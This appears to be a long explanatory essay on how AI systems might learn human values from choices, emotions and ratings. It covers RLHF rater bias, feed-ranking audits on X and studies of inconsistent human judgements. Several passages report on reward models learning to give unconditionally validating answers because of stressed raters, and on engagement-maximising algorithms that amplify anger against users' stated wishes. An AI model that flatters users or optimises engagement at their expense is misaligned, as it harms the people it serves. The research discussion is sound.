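
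To get more rankings from the rule, an observer has to discard some of the person's choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this if there is evidence that she misunderstood her options, as on a night when she misread the clock. But at eleven she usually knows what she is choosing. Discarding those choices because she was tired would require a reason to think that tiredness makes them wrong rather than merely different, and the rule doesn't provide one.

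Many behavioural economists do go further. They treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this *preference purification*. They argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that it implicitly models a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. There may be no such agent with preferences to recover. Even if the woman at eleven had a correct belief about Saturdays and unlimited attention and memory, she couldn't work out how much weight tomorrow should have just by reasoning correctly, so any figure that purification produced would come from the economist.

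One reply is that purification doesn't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. A purified preference can then be one that fits with the rest of her attitudes, even if no part of her reasoned its way to it. By this standard, something is wrong at eleven, when she intends to be asleep, knows that another video will prevent it and presses play. But she could remove the conflict by giving up either the plan or the video, so the phone can't identify the mistake from coherence alone.

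### Errors that save effort

Some apparent mistakes may be a sensible way of coping with limited time and attention. This is the idea behind *resource rationality*, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in a 2020 review. It judges the procedure a person uses to decide, and counts the cost of thinking:

value of a procedure = expected reward of the choices it produces − cost of the thinking it requires

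Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give several examples. People who overestimate the chance of extreme events may be sampling possibilities efficiently, given how few they can consider. People who share false information may be conserving attention. Habits let people act without planning when time is short.

Suppose again that sleep is worth 2 to the woman and videos 1. Thinking the matter through at eleven, when she is tired, takes effort equal to a loss of 0.4. It gets her to bed on three nights in ten, for an average gain of 0.3, so she does better to press play without thinking. Turning on a permanent lock one afternoon would take very little effort and gain her 1 every night. On these figures, if she made a mistake, she made it on the afternoon when she could have set up the lock and didn't.

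An observer who could assume any amount of mental effort could excuse any choice. If thinking at eleven takes enough effort, every late night is rational. But we can test claims about effort. If effort keeps her watching, she should stop more often when the app pauses for a minute after each video, since pressing play would no longer be the easy option. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues value resource rationality partly because researchers can use it to identify errors that people might make and then look for them.

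They also suggest that a machine could give more weight to decisions people deliberate over longer. But deliberation time is a crude measure, because the woman accepts the lock at noon in two seconds, while at eleven she may argue with herself for ten minutes before she gives in.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that resource rationality might also avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it restricts how people might plan. It excludes the anti-greedy planner. Unless the observer also restricts what the woman might want, though, it doesn't exclude the greedy pair, according to which she never makes a mistake. The equation needs her rewards as an input, so the phone can't use the equation alone to work out whether sleep is worth 2 or 0.5 to her.

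### Norms for the assistant's role

Each of these procedures tries to find better preferences for the machine to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for an AI system that helps someone across many parts of life. A preference leaves out the reasons behind it, such as health or independence, and those reasons would help a machine predict what the person would endorse in a new situation. Some values may also have no common scale. A person might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may rank neither option higher and still not regard them as equal.

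*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference. These participants may have no complete preference ranking for a machine to recover.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore align an AI system with the norms appropriate to its role. For narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, people are usually willing to trade off their values against one another, and a learned reward can work well enough. A general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, which doesn't presume to know what a person values or assume that a preference from one part of her life applies to another. If her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and stays neutral about which is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests,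 lets those values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people too.

When the woman asks for a new series at half past eleven, such an assistant could remind her of her plan and then help with whatever she chooses, without deciding whether watching is a mistake.

But the assistant can't always avoid the question. Suppose she tells it to stop mentioning the plan. If her values can override her requests, the assistant has to work out whether this request reflects her values, which again requires a standard for mistakes. The best reply is that people can agree about what an assistant may do without agreeing about what is good for her. Someone who disapproves of late nights and someone who enjoys them might both want it to remind her once and then drop the subject.

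Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the norms. They recognise that a majority can be wrong. If most of the people who judge an AI system's answers don't notice a form of discrimination, the system will probably learn to cause harm. Li adds that people can differ even within one workplace. Nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus on diagnosis and treatment. A system trained on their pooled judgements could fit neither group. Negotiation also takes time and institutions, so groups with less of either could get AI systems that serve them worse.

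### The same evening under each standard

The table applies all six standards to the woman's choice at eleven.

| Standard | Is watching a mistake? | What evidence could show |
|---|---|---|
| Her verdict on reflection | Yes at breakfast, no on Saturday | Whether her answer settles when people ask at other times and in other words |
| Full information | Yes, if the truth about Saturdays would change her mind | What she does after learning the truth |
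| Coherent extrapolated volition | Probably no verdict, because people's wishes about bedtimes diverge | Very little, since nobody can run the procedure |
| Choices that hold in every condition | No verdict | Whether her choices also reverse at other hours or with other displays |
| Resource rationality | Not at eleven, on the figures above, but failing to set up the lock may be | Whether she stops when stopping takes less effort |
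| Norms for the assistant's role | The assistant usually need not decide | Whether people agree on what an assistant should do |

Some of these disagreements depend on facts that the phone could collect in a few weeks with her cooperation. The phone could show her how slow she is on Mondays, add the one-minute pause after each video and ask for her opinion at random times. If she stopped watching once she knew about Mondays, she had been mistaken about the facts, and most of the standards would allow the phone to tell her so. If the pause was enough to send her to bed, the effort of stopping was probably much of the reason she had kept watching.

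But suppose neither made any difference, and she continued to regret the videos at breakfast and defend them on Saturdays. Someone who sided with her breakfast judgment and someone who sided with her Saturday judgment could both predict everything she does and says, and still disagree about whether she was making a mistake. More data would not help, because they disagree about which judgment should determine how she spends her evenings.

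The phone can sometimes act without settling what makes a choice a mistake. Under all six standards, it may offer her a lock at noon that she is free to refuse. Locking the app without asking is harder to justify. It would be right if her breakfast verdict has authority and wrong if her Saturday verdict does, and a good assistant would not decide for her which verdict has authority.

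## Emotion as a source of error and of information about values

The woman's regret at breakfast and her relief at eleven, when nobody wants anything from her, are both feelings. Suppose she quarrels one day with a colleague who cheated a friend of hers, and that night she watches videos until two. Her anger makes that night a poor guide to how much she likes videos, but it is also good evidence that she cares about her friend. She might not want to be rid of the anger, because she would think less of herself if she had stayed calm.

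Emotion can therefore play three roles in value learning. It *distorts* a choice when it comes from something unrelated to the options, or when a person in one state wrongly predicts what they will want in another. It *informs* a choice when it responds to what is at stake. And it can be *part of what is valued*, as grief is for many people who have lost someone they loved. Her anger plays all three roles in a single evening, so a machine has to identify what caused the feeling and which choice it affected, rather than treat some kinds of emotion as reliable and others as unreliable.

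### Moods, hunger and craving

In 1983 the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. They seemed to discount a mood once they noticed where it came from. But later researchers found little sign of the weather effect in much larger samples.

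Other judgements also seem to be unaffected by unrelated moods. *The (Null) Effects of Happiness on Affective Polarization* reports five survey experiments in three countries. In one experiment, photographs and writing tasks made people happier but had no effect on their hostility towards political opponents and no significant effect on their belief in conspiracy theories or their ability to recognise deepfakes.

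There is better evidence that bodily states such as hunger, thirst and craving affect what people want, and that people fail to allow for this. The economist George Loewenstein calls this failure a *hot-cold empathy gap*. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* explains that people in a "cold" state, who are not thirsty, afraid or craving anything, underestimate how much a "hot" state would change their preferences. For example, smokers who weren't craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value one during a craving.

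In 2003 Leaf Van Boven and Loewenstein asked visitors to a gym to imagine being lost in the woods overnight without food or water. Of those who had just exercised, 92% predicted that thirst would bother them more than hunger, compared with 61% of those who were about to exercise. Everyone imagined the same situation, so the difference came from how thirsty they were when they answered.

*Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers' Food Preferences* found a similar effect with real purchases. Hungry people in a food auction overvalued products compared with people who had eaten, even products they would receive when they were full.

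Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed a simple formula for such errors in 2003. Let r(x, s) be the reward of option x to a person in state s. When someone in state s predicts what x will be worth in a different state s′, the prediction falls between the two true values:

predicted reward = (1 − α) × r(x, s′) + α × r(x, s)

At α = 0 the prediction is correct, and at α = 1 the person assumes they will always feel as they do now.

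Suppose sleep is always worth 2 to the woman. Videos are worth 1 on an ordinary night but 3 after a quarrel, because they stop her from going over it in bed. At noon she is calm, and her α is 0.6. She predicts that videos after a quarrel would be worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 for sleep, so she locks the app for the whole week without an exception for bad days. On the night of the quarrel she would be better off with the videos, at least if she would stand by valuing them at 3.

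Asking people when they are calm is therefore only a partial solution. It removes the influence of momentary emotion, but calm people misjudge upset ones. The same problem affects decisions for others. *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* reports that people who make decisions for patients tend to rate the patients' quality of life lower than the patients do.

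### When raters are in different states

The comparisons that developers use to train language models also come from people in particular states. If rewards depend on the rater's state s, the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A over B depends on r(A, s) − r(B, s). A bad mood that takes one point off both answers therefore leaves the probability unchanged. A state biases the comparison when it favours one answer over the other, and some states are selective in this way. *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving* tested people in treatment for opioid addiction shortly after a dose of their medication and again about 24 hours later. When they craved opioids more, they would pay more for foods and other goods they associated with their drug use, but not for other goods they liked equally well.

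Suppose a user tells a chatbot she can't sleep after a quarrel at work. Answer A offers sympathy and suggests how she might raise the matter with her colleague. Answer B says she was completely right. Calm raters favour A by 0.5 points. Raters stressed for reasons unrelated to the answers favour B by 1.5 points and provide 40% of the labels.

| Raters | Share of labels | Reward of A minus reward of B | Probability of choosing A |
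|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60% | 0.5 | 62% |
| Stressed | 40% | −1.5 | 18% |
| Pooled | 100% | −0.21 | 45% |

The pooled probability that a rater prefers A is 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.18 ≈ 0.45. A reward model fitted to this probability scores B 0.21 points higher than A, although most of the labels come from calm raters, who prefer A. With these strengths of preference, B scores higher when stressed raters provide more than about 28% of the labels.

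More labels only make the reward model more likely to rank B above A. With 100 independent labels, there is about a one in eight chance that most favour A, but with 10,000 there is practically no chance. Testing the reward model against further labels from the same mix of raters, as developers usually do, would not reveal the problem, because a model that prefers B will match those labels better than one that prefers A.

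In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters' emotional states may bias preference data in practice. They argue that raters often work for the same few contractors, under the same schedules and pressures, and that some may see distressing material. If their state shifts for a long period and affects their judgements in one direction, averaging the ratings does not remove the effect.

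Shared conditions also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which 1,000 raters are in groups of 200 and the labels within each group have a correlation of 0.1. These raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the size of the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to estimate.

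They expect raters under strain to prefer answers that validate the user immediately and unconditionally and are slow to move on to advice. They derive five predictions from this. Raters should favour such answers more strongly the longer they have been exposed to distressing content. Models trained on their ratings should show this style mainly when users write about trauma or loneliness, and hardly at all when users ask for facts. Models trained with different groups of raters should differ most in their replies to emotional messages. On those messages, affected models should offer more validation relative to advice. When a message falls between a request for support and a safety risk, affected models should be more inclined to offer support than to refuse.

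The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data confirming the effect. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of one openly available language model, from successive stages of its training, and measure the style of the replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that even a positive result would not show that stressed raters were the cause, because the versions also differ in training data and method. The prediction about exposure would test the mechanism most directly, but testing it requires records that only the companies and their contractors have. Most of the published evidence of strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers.

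The size of the effect is also unknown. In one of the paper's illustrations, stress changes the probability of a choice by 15 percentage points and affects 20% of the labels, which shifts the average by 3 points. That would reverse the order of two answers only if they were almost tied. The reversal in the table requires a 44-point difference between stressed and calm raters.

The calm raters may also be wrong. They are judging what would help someone who is upset, and the hot-cold empathy gap may lead them to misjudge this. A stressed rater may know better how the advice in answer A would feel at midnight. The stressed raters' preference is a distortion if it comes from their working day but could be informative if it comes from recognising the user's situation, and the label is the same in both cases.

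### Feelings that respond to what is at stake

According to *appraisal theory*, feelings can be informative because an emotion results from assessing an event against what one cares about. The psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus developed the theory from the 1960s onwards. In their account, a person registers, often without deliberating, whether the event helps or harms something important, whether they expected it, who is responsible and whether they can do anything about it. Harm caused by someone else tends to produce anger, harm the person caused produces guilt, and a threat they may not be able to avert produces fear.

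If this is right, the woman's anger at her colleague reveals that she values her friend's interests and believes the colleague acted deliberately. Her choices about videos reveal neither. If she learned that the colleague had made an honest mistake, her anger should fade, but she should still value her friend's interests.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued that people can't decide well without emotion. *There Are No Machines of Loving Grace Without People* (MacCleery, 2026) describes Damasio's patients, who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in emotion. Many could still analyse a problem and explain the trade-offs, but they made bad decisions or none at all. Damasio proposed that imagining an outcome normally produces a bodily signal, which he called a *somatic marker*, and that people compare these signals when they choose.

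In the 1990s Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but include penalties so large that players lose an average of $250 over ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card, but their penalties are small enough that players gain $250 over ten cards. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks, while the patients kept returning to the bad ones. Healthy players, unlike the patients, also began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it.

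Later work weakened this interpretation. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players in more detail during the game and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. Their choices therefore did not require a bodily signal that came before conscious knowledge. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks start with a run of wins, so players learn to like them and must then change their minds. When they rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with the same kind of brain damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients may have done badly in the original task because they were slow to abandon decks that had paid off at first.

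Damasio's descriptions of his patients' lives still suggest that people with impaired emotions struggle to make decisions. But the gambling task doesn't show that feelings contain information people couldn't get by thinking.

One finding from the task also suggests that feelings unrelated to a decision can sometimes improve it. In *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach*, moderately hungry people chose better cards than people who had eaten. In another of the paper's studies, hungry people did better on a test of waiting for larger rewards and were no more willing to take risks. The paper's explanation is that hot states such as hunger make people rely more on their feelings, which helps in complex decisions with uncertain outcomes. That explanation assumes the task rewards intuition, which Maia and McClelland dispute. Still, a machine that ignored every choice people made while hungry would have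 discarded some of the better choices in this experiment.

### Feelings that people would not give up

A machine could understand what a feeling indicates and still treat the feeling itself wrongly. Suppose a man's closest friend dies and a drug could remove his grief by the next morning. Many people in his position would refuse it. They may see grief as part of having loved the friend, and they would be disturbed to feel nothing. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum offered one explanation in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), arguing that emotions are judgements about the importance of things we don't control. On that view, a man who felt no grief would fail to recognise what he had lost.

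A reward function can represent this if it depends on the feeling as well as the event. Suppose that, by the man's values, a life is worth 10 if his friend is alive, 0 if the friend is dead and he grieves, and −3 if the friend is dead and he feels nothing. A machine that learned from his past would have data on only the first two cases. Grief always accompanies the lower value in those data, so the machine could reasonably infer that grief is the problem and recommend the drug. More data on his ordinary life would not correct this inference, because the third case never arises until someone offers the drug.

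A rule that machines should never reduce a painful emotion would be just as bad as a rule that they always should. People seek treatment for grief that does not ease and for anxiety when there is no real danger. In the first week, a grieving man might refuse a drug that would dull his grief, but after two years he might want help. So a machine can't tell whether he values his grief just by identifying the emotion. It would have to ask him, and his answer would depend on how he felt that day.

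### Systems that learned from impulses

Social media companies already infer what people want from behaviour that is often impulsive. Their ranking algorithms choose posts by predicting *engagement*, such as likes, replies and time spent watching. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform could harm its users even if the company running it had no interest in selling advertising and only wanted to make them happy.

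In their model, a user consists of two decision-makers. *System 2* thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. While it remains interested, each item gives it an average value of v, and time spent on the app means giving up W, the value of what the user would otherwise be doing. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. *System 1* is impulsive. With probability p, an item triggers it, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*, the quality that makes potato chips hard to stop eating.

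A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, the user gets something out of the items, and in the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going:

expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, system 2 doesn't open the app. Suppose a video is worth 1.5 to the woman while she is interested, and her time is worth 1.

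| Content | q | p | Videos watched | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.75 | 0.67 | 6 | 0 |
| Slightly more again | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can observe only how many videos she watches. An average of five could mean that she is better off than at the start or that she has lost half the benefit, and an experiment that compared the two designs by viewing time would find no difference. As moreishness rises, viewing rises steadily and then drops to zero when she deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

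Moreishness isn't always harmful, because content that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of each video rises from 1.5 to 1.5 + p. The woman is then best off when p is 0.5, where she watches five videos and gains 3. But a platform that maximised engagement would raise p to about 0.84, where she watches more than nine and gains nothing.

The model is theoretical, and it assumes that when her breakfast and Saturday judgments conflict, the preferences of system 2 are her real ones. To find out whether the gap exists on a real platform, researchers need to ask users what they want and compare their answers with what the algorithm shows them.

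For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users of Twitter, now called X, in the United States in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw the tweets in random order and reported which emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

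The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the chronological tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) overall and 0.75 SD for political tweets. The SD is based on how much the answers for the chronological tweets varied. Readers also felt angrier, by 0.27 SD overall and 0.37 SD for political tweets, and they felt worse about their political opponents. They felt slightly happier as well, so the algorithm amplified emotion in general, but anger much more than happiness.

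Overall, users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 SD), but they wanted to see its political tweets less than the chronological political ones (by 0.18 SD). The difference is modest, but it matters because earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm switched on. Someone judging by behaviour alone would take that extra time as approval.

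Milli and colleagues also reordered each user's roughly twenty tweets by what the user said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but largely by removing tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Users who stopped to reflect still liked to see their own side attack the other, so not every unpleasant preference is an impulse. The small pool of tweets limited the reordering, and the study measured a single moment, so it can't show lasting effects.

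A newer audit compared the algorithm with people's values in general. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from these users' feeds, then measured how closely each user's ranking of the values matched the posts. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and −1 the reverse. The average was 0.30 for posts from accounts that users followed, but −0.15 for the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

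Replies may explain part of the gap. The posts that people liked or shared matched their values fairly well, but those they replied to matched much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's published code weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If people reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm will show them more such posts, and they will reply again.

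On this explanation, the algorithm wrongly counts an angry reply in the post's favour. Under appraisal theory, the reply is a sign that the post harmed something the user cares about. A system that interpreted the anger correctly could learn a lot about the user's values from the same reply.

Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation causally, and their data on individual behaviour cover only 961 labelled actions from 149 people. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) also found that X's algorithm showed more toxic, polarising and political content than the feed of followed accounts, but its results suggest a different cause. The algorithm amplified polarising content more for left-leaning users (by 36.9%) than for right-leaning ones, but it amplified right-leaning content for both groups. This fits a general tilt towards right-leaning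 content better than a response to each user's behaviour. Such a tilt would produce a mismatch for Democrats even if they never replied to anything.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) provides evidence from a controlled experiment that the ranking rule itself can cause harm. Rankings that both rewarded engagement and adapted to the audience increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content.

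Feeds can also change the evidence a machine would learn from. In a randomised experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, summarised by Nature Asia in 2026, people assigned to the algorithmic feed adopted more conservative policy priorities and became more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching other users back to the chronological feed had little effect on their views or on whom they followed. The algorithm therefore partly shapes the list of followed accounts, which the audits treat as a record of deliberate choice.

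### Reading values from emotional expressions

If feelings respond to what people care about, a machine could try to work backwards from a feeling to its causes. The calculation is another use of Bayes' rule:

P(values, beliefs | event, expression) ∝ P(expression | event, values, beliefs) × P(values, beliefs)

In a 2018 study, Yang Wu and colleagues found that participants who saw how a character reacted to an event could work out what the character had wanted. They were worse at working out what the character had believed, unless they also saw the character's reaction to the expected outcome. A Bayesian model closely matched the participants' judgements.

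Houlihan and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, built a fuller model of how people reason about feelings. They used a television game in which two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share the pot. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model uses a player's choice to infer what the player wanted and expected, including how much they cared about fairness and their reputation. It then compares the result with those wishes and expectations to predict how strongly the player feels each of 20 emotions, such as relief, guilt and envy.

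The model's predictions came close to those of human observers. A version that assumed players cared only about money did worse, so observers must have been considering the players' social values. But the model was judged against what observers *thought* the players felt, so if observers share a mistaken theory of emotion, the model has learned the mistake. The model also relies on a game with simple rules and a known set of possible motives.

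In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Yuchen Cui and colleagues studied the facial reactions of people watching a simulated taxi pick up passengers and run into obstacles. The viewers had a reason to care how well the taxi did. A neural network learned to estimate from their reactions how good or bad each event was. It could then rank the events in the taxi task, improve the taxi's driving from live reactions, and judge a robot arm's movements in a different task. This kind of evidence is easy to collect because the viewers only had to watch. But to train the network, the researchers had to decide in advance which events were good.

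Faces are a less reliable guide outside such experiments. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded in a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, that people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations. Angry people often don't scowl, and people who scowl may just be concentrating. Expressions are also behaviour, like speech, so the observer still has to assume that people tend to smile at what they value.

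The woman's phone would face both problems. Suppose it locks the video app at eleven and its camera records her frowning. Before the frown, the phone assigns a 50% probability to her wanting the videos more than the sleep. If she would frown 60% of the time when she wants the videos more and 20% when she wants the sleep more, the frown raises that probability to 75%. But on the night of the quarrel, she might frown at anything, say 80% of the time if she wants the videos more and 70% if she wants the sleep more. The frown then raises the probability only to 53%. To interpret the frown correctly, the phone needs information about the quarrel. Even then, the frown is evidence of what she wants at eleven, and the phone would have to check again at breakfast whether she was glad of the lock.

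## What human ratings of AI answers measure

Developers who train language models ask raters directly which of two answers is better, or how many points out of 100 an answer deserves. Many things besides the rater's values can affect the rating, including her emotional state, the wording of the question and how much of each answer she noticed.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, identify three assumptions behind RLHF data: the rater has a preference about the answer, the rating task captures that preference, and averaging recovers the truth when raters disagree. Many researchers dispute the third assumption, because people who disagree may have different values. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two. If a rater has no preference about an answer, no method of combining ratings can recover one.

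They accept that the assumptions are reasonable for many tasks. If one answer is clear and correct and the other is nonsense, raters understand what they are judging and would probably judge it the same way next week. The assumptions are less secure when raters decide whether an answer is harmful, politically neutral or supportive enough for someone in distress. Developers need these ratings most if they want a model to learn values.

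### Opinions formed while answering

Survey researchers encountered this problem long before chatbots existed. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many people seemed to have answered without having a stable opinion. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can change a survey's results dramatically.

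In other cases people form a preference only when someone asks for it. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of their options in mind and construct one from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. The method of asking can then affect the result. In experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Developers collect both choices and scores, so raters could similarly choose one answer in a comparison but give the other a higher score.

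A constructed preference still contains some information. The woman's judgments at breakfast and on Saturday each reflected something she cares about, though neither predicts well what she would say in other circumstances.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response in RLHF data. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people talk to language models and score the replies. Each row of the table gives one rater's scores for the same reply to the same message.

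| Kind of response | What produces it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to give a score | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgement from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artefact | The rater misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's message |
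| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may not be settled yet | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement |

They recommend leaving out non-attitudes, interpreting constructed preferences with caution, fixing the task when it produces artefacts, and training without such reservations only on genuine preferences. Repeating questions can help tell the four apart, but it doesn't reveal every problem. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same scores every time, even though the two are measuring different things.

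### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often people rate similar items inconsistently, using PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Software that compares the meaning of texts found pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. In a larger pool of about 43,900 similar pairs in PRISM, the rate was 55%, so the figure depends heavily on which pairs one includes.

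The PluriHarms figure overstates how often people contradicted themselves. All 673 cases come from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one request more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. In one of the four, one request asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it records. By the researchers' coding, raters scored the more harmful request over 15 points higher in about 106 cases, as they should have, but these cases are still among the 240 counted as contradictions.

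The three pairs that differed only in wording are a better test. In 16.7% of 281 cases, the rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

Such contradictions still matter after averaging if they tend to go in the same direction. One pair of requests asked how to take an app apart to find its security weaknesses. For 22% of raters, the two scores were more than 30 points apart, but the differences almost cancelled out, giving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor pair, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If the two reactor requests are equivalent, the wording produced a bias of about 15 points. But one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and someone could reasonably find the first reactor request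 more worrying because it mentions ignoring alarms.

In PRISM, only 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs were exact repeats, with the same message, reply and model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. They selected the 44 because the scores differed, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often raters give the same score twice.

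Nobody can directly observe whether a rater has a preference, so the classification also relied on the topic of the exchange. All 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk counted as non-attitudes because nobody could plausibly have a view about them. This makes sense for the greeting with scores of 10, 50 and 100, but it is less convincing for a polite reply to a user's thanks, which one rater scored 100 and 50. PRISM raters score replies as part of a conversation, and the same closing remark might seem better after good advice than after bad.

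### Leaving out the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistency changes the combined verdict. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of her scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her scores

A ratio well below 1 means a rater scored requests on the same theme similarly. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. According to the paper, filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The underlying simulation repeatedly drew panels of five raters and used a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. There were 17 reversals with only the more consistent raters and 11 with only the less consistent ones, but the paper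 doesn't explain how the 18.6% follows from these counts.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent judgements tend to be permissive rather than randomly noisy. However, their ratio doesn't compare two ratings of the same request. Suppose two raters use the whole scale across the dataset, and both score five privacy requests that range from trivial to serious. One gives 90, 90, 95, 95 and 100, while the other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The second rater has a much higher ratio and a lower average, but she may be the more careful of the two, and she might give the same scores next month. Removing her would make the verdicts stricter but not necessarily more accurate.

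The 18.6% therefore shows that small panels' results depend on who is on them, but not which panel is right. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a trained reward model.

### Asking the same people again

A simpler test of stability is to have the same person repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

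Such a result does not show that people lacked preferences, because random slips alone could produce it. Someone who picks her favoured answer with probability p makes the same choice twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If participants choose the answer they prefer with probability p = 0.8, two ratings of the same comparison agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The participants could therefore have had a stable preference in every comparison and slipped one time in five. They could also have had firm preferences in 36% of comparisons and guessed in the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 is also 0.68. Averaging repeated ratings would recover a preference in every comparison in the first case, but in only about a third of them in the second. One repeat isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. If the ratings are independent, it takes at least four ratings of each comparison.

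People's general views about AI may be steadier than their choices between particular answers. For *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers showed 530 PRISM participants their own descriptions of ideal AI behaviour from about 22 months earlier, and 92% said these still represented their preferences. But agreeing with an old answer is easier than giving the same answer again unprompted.

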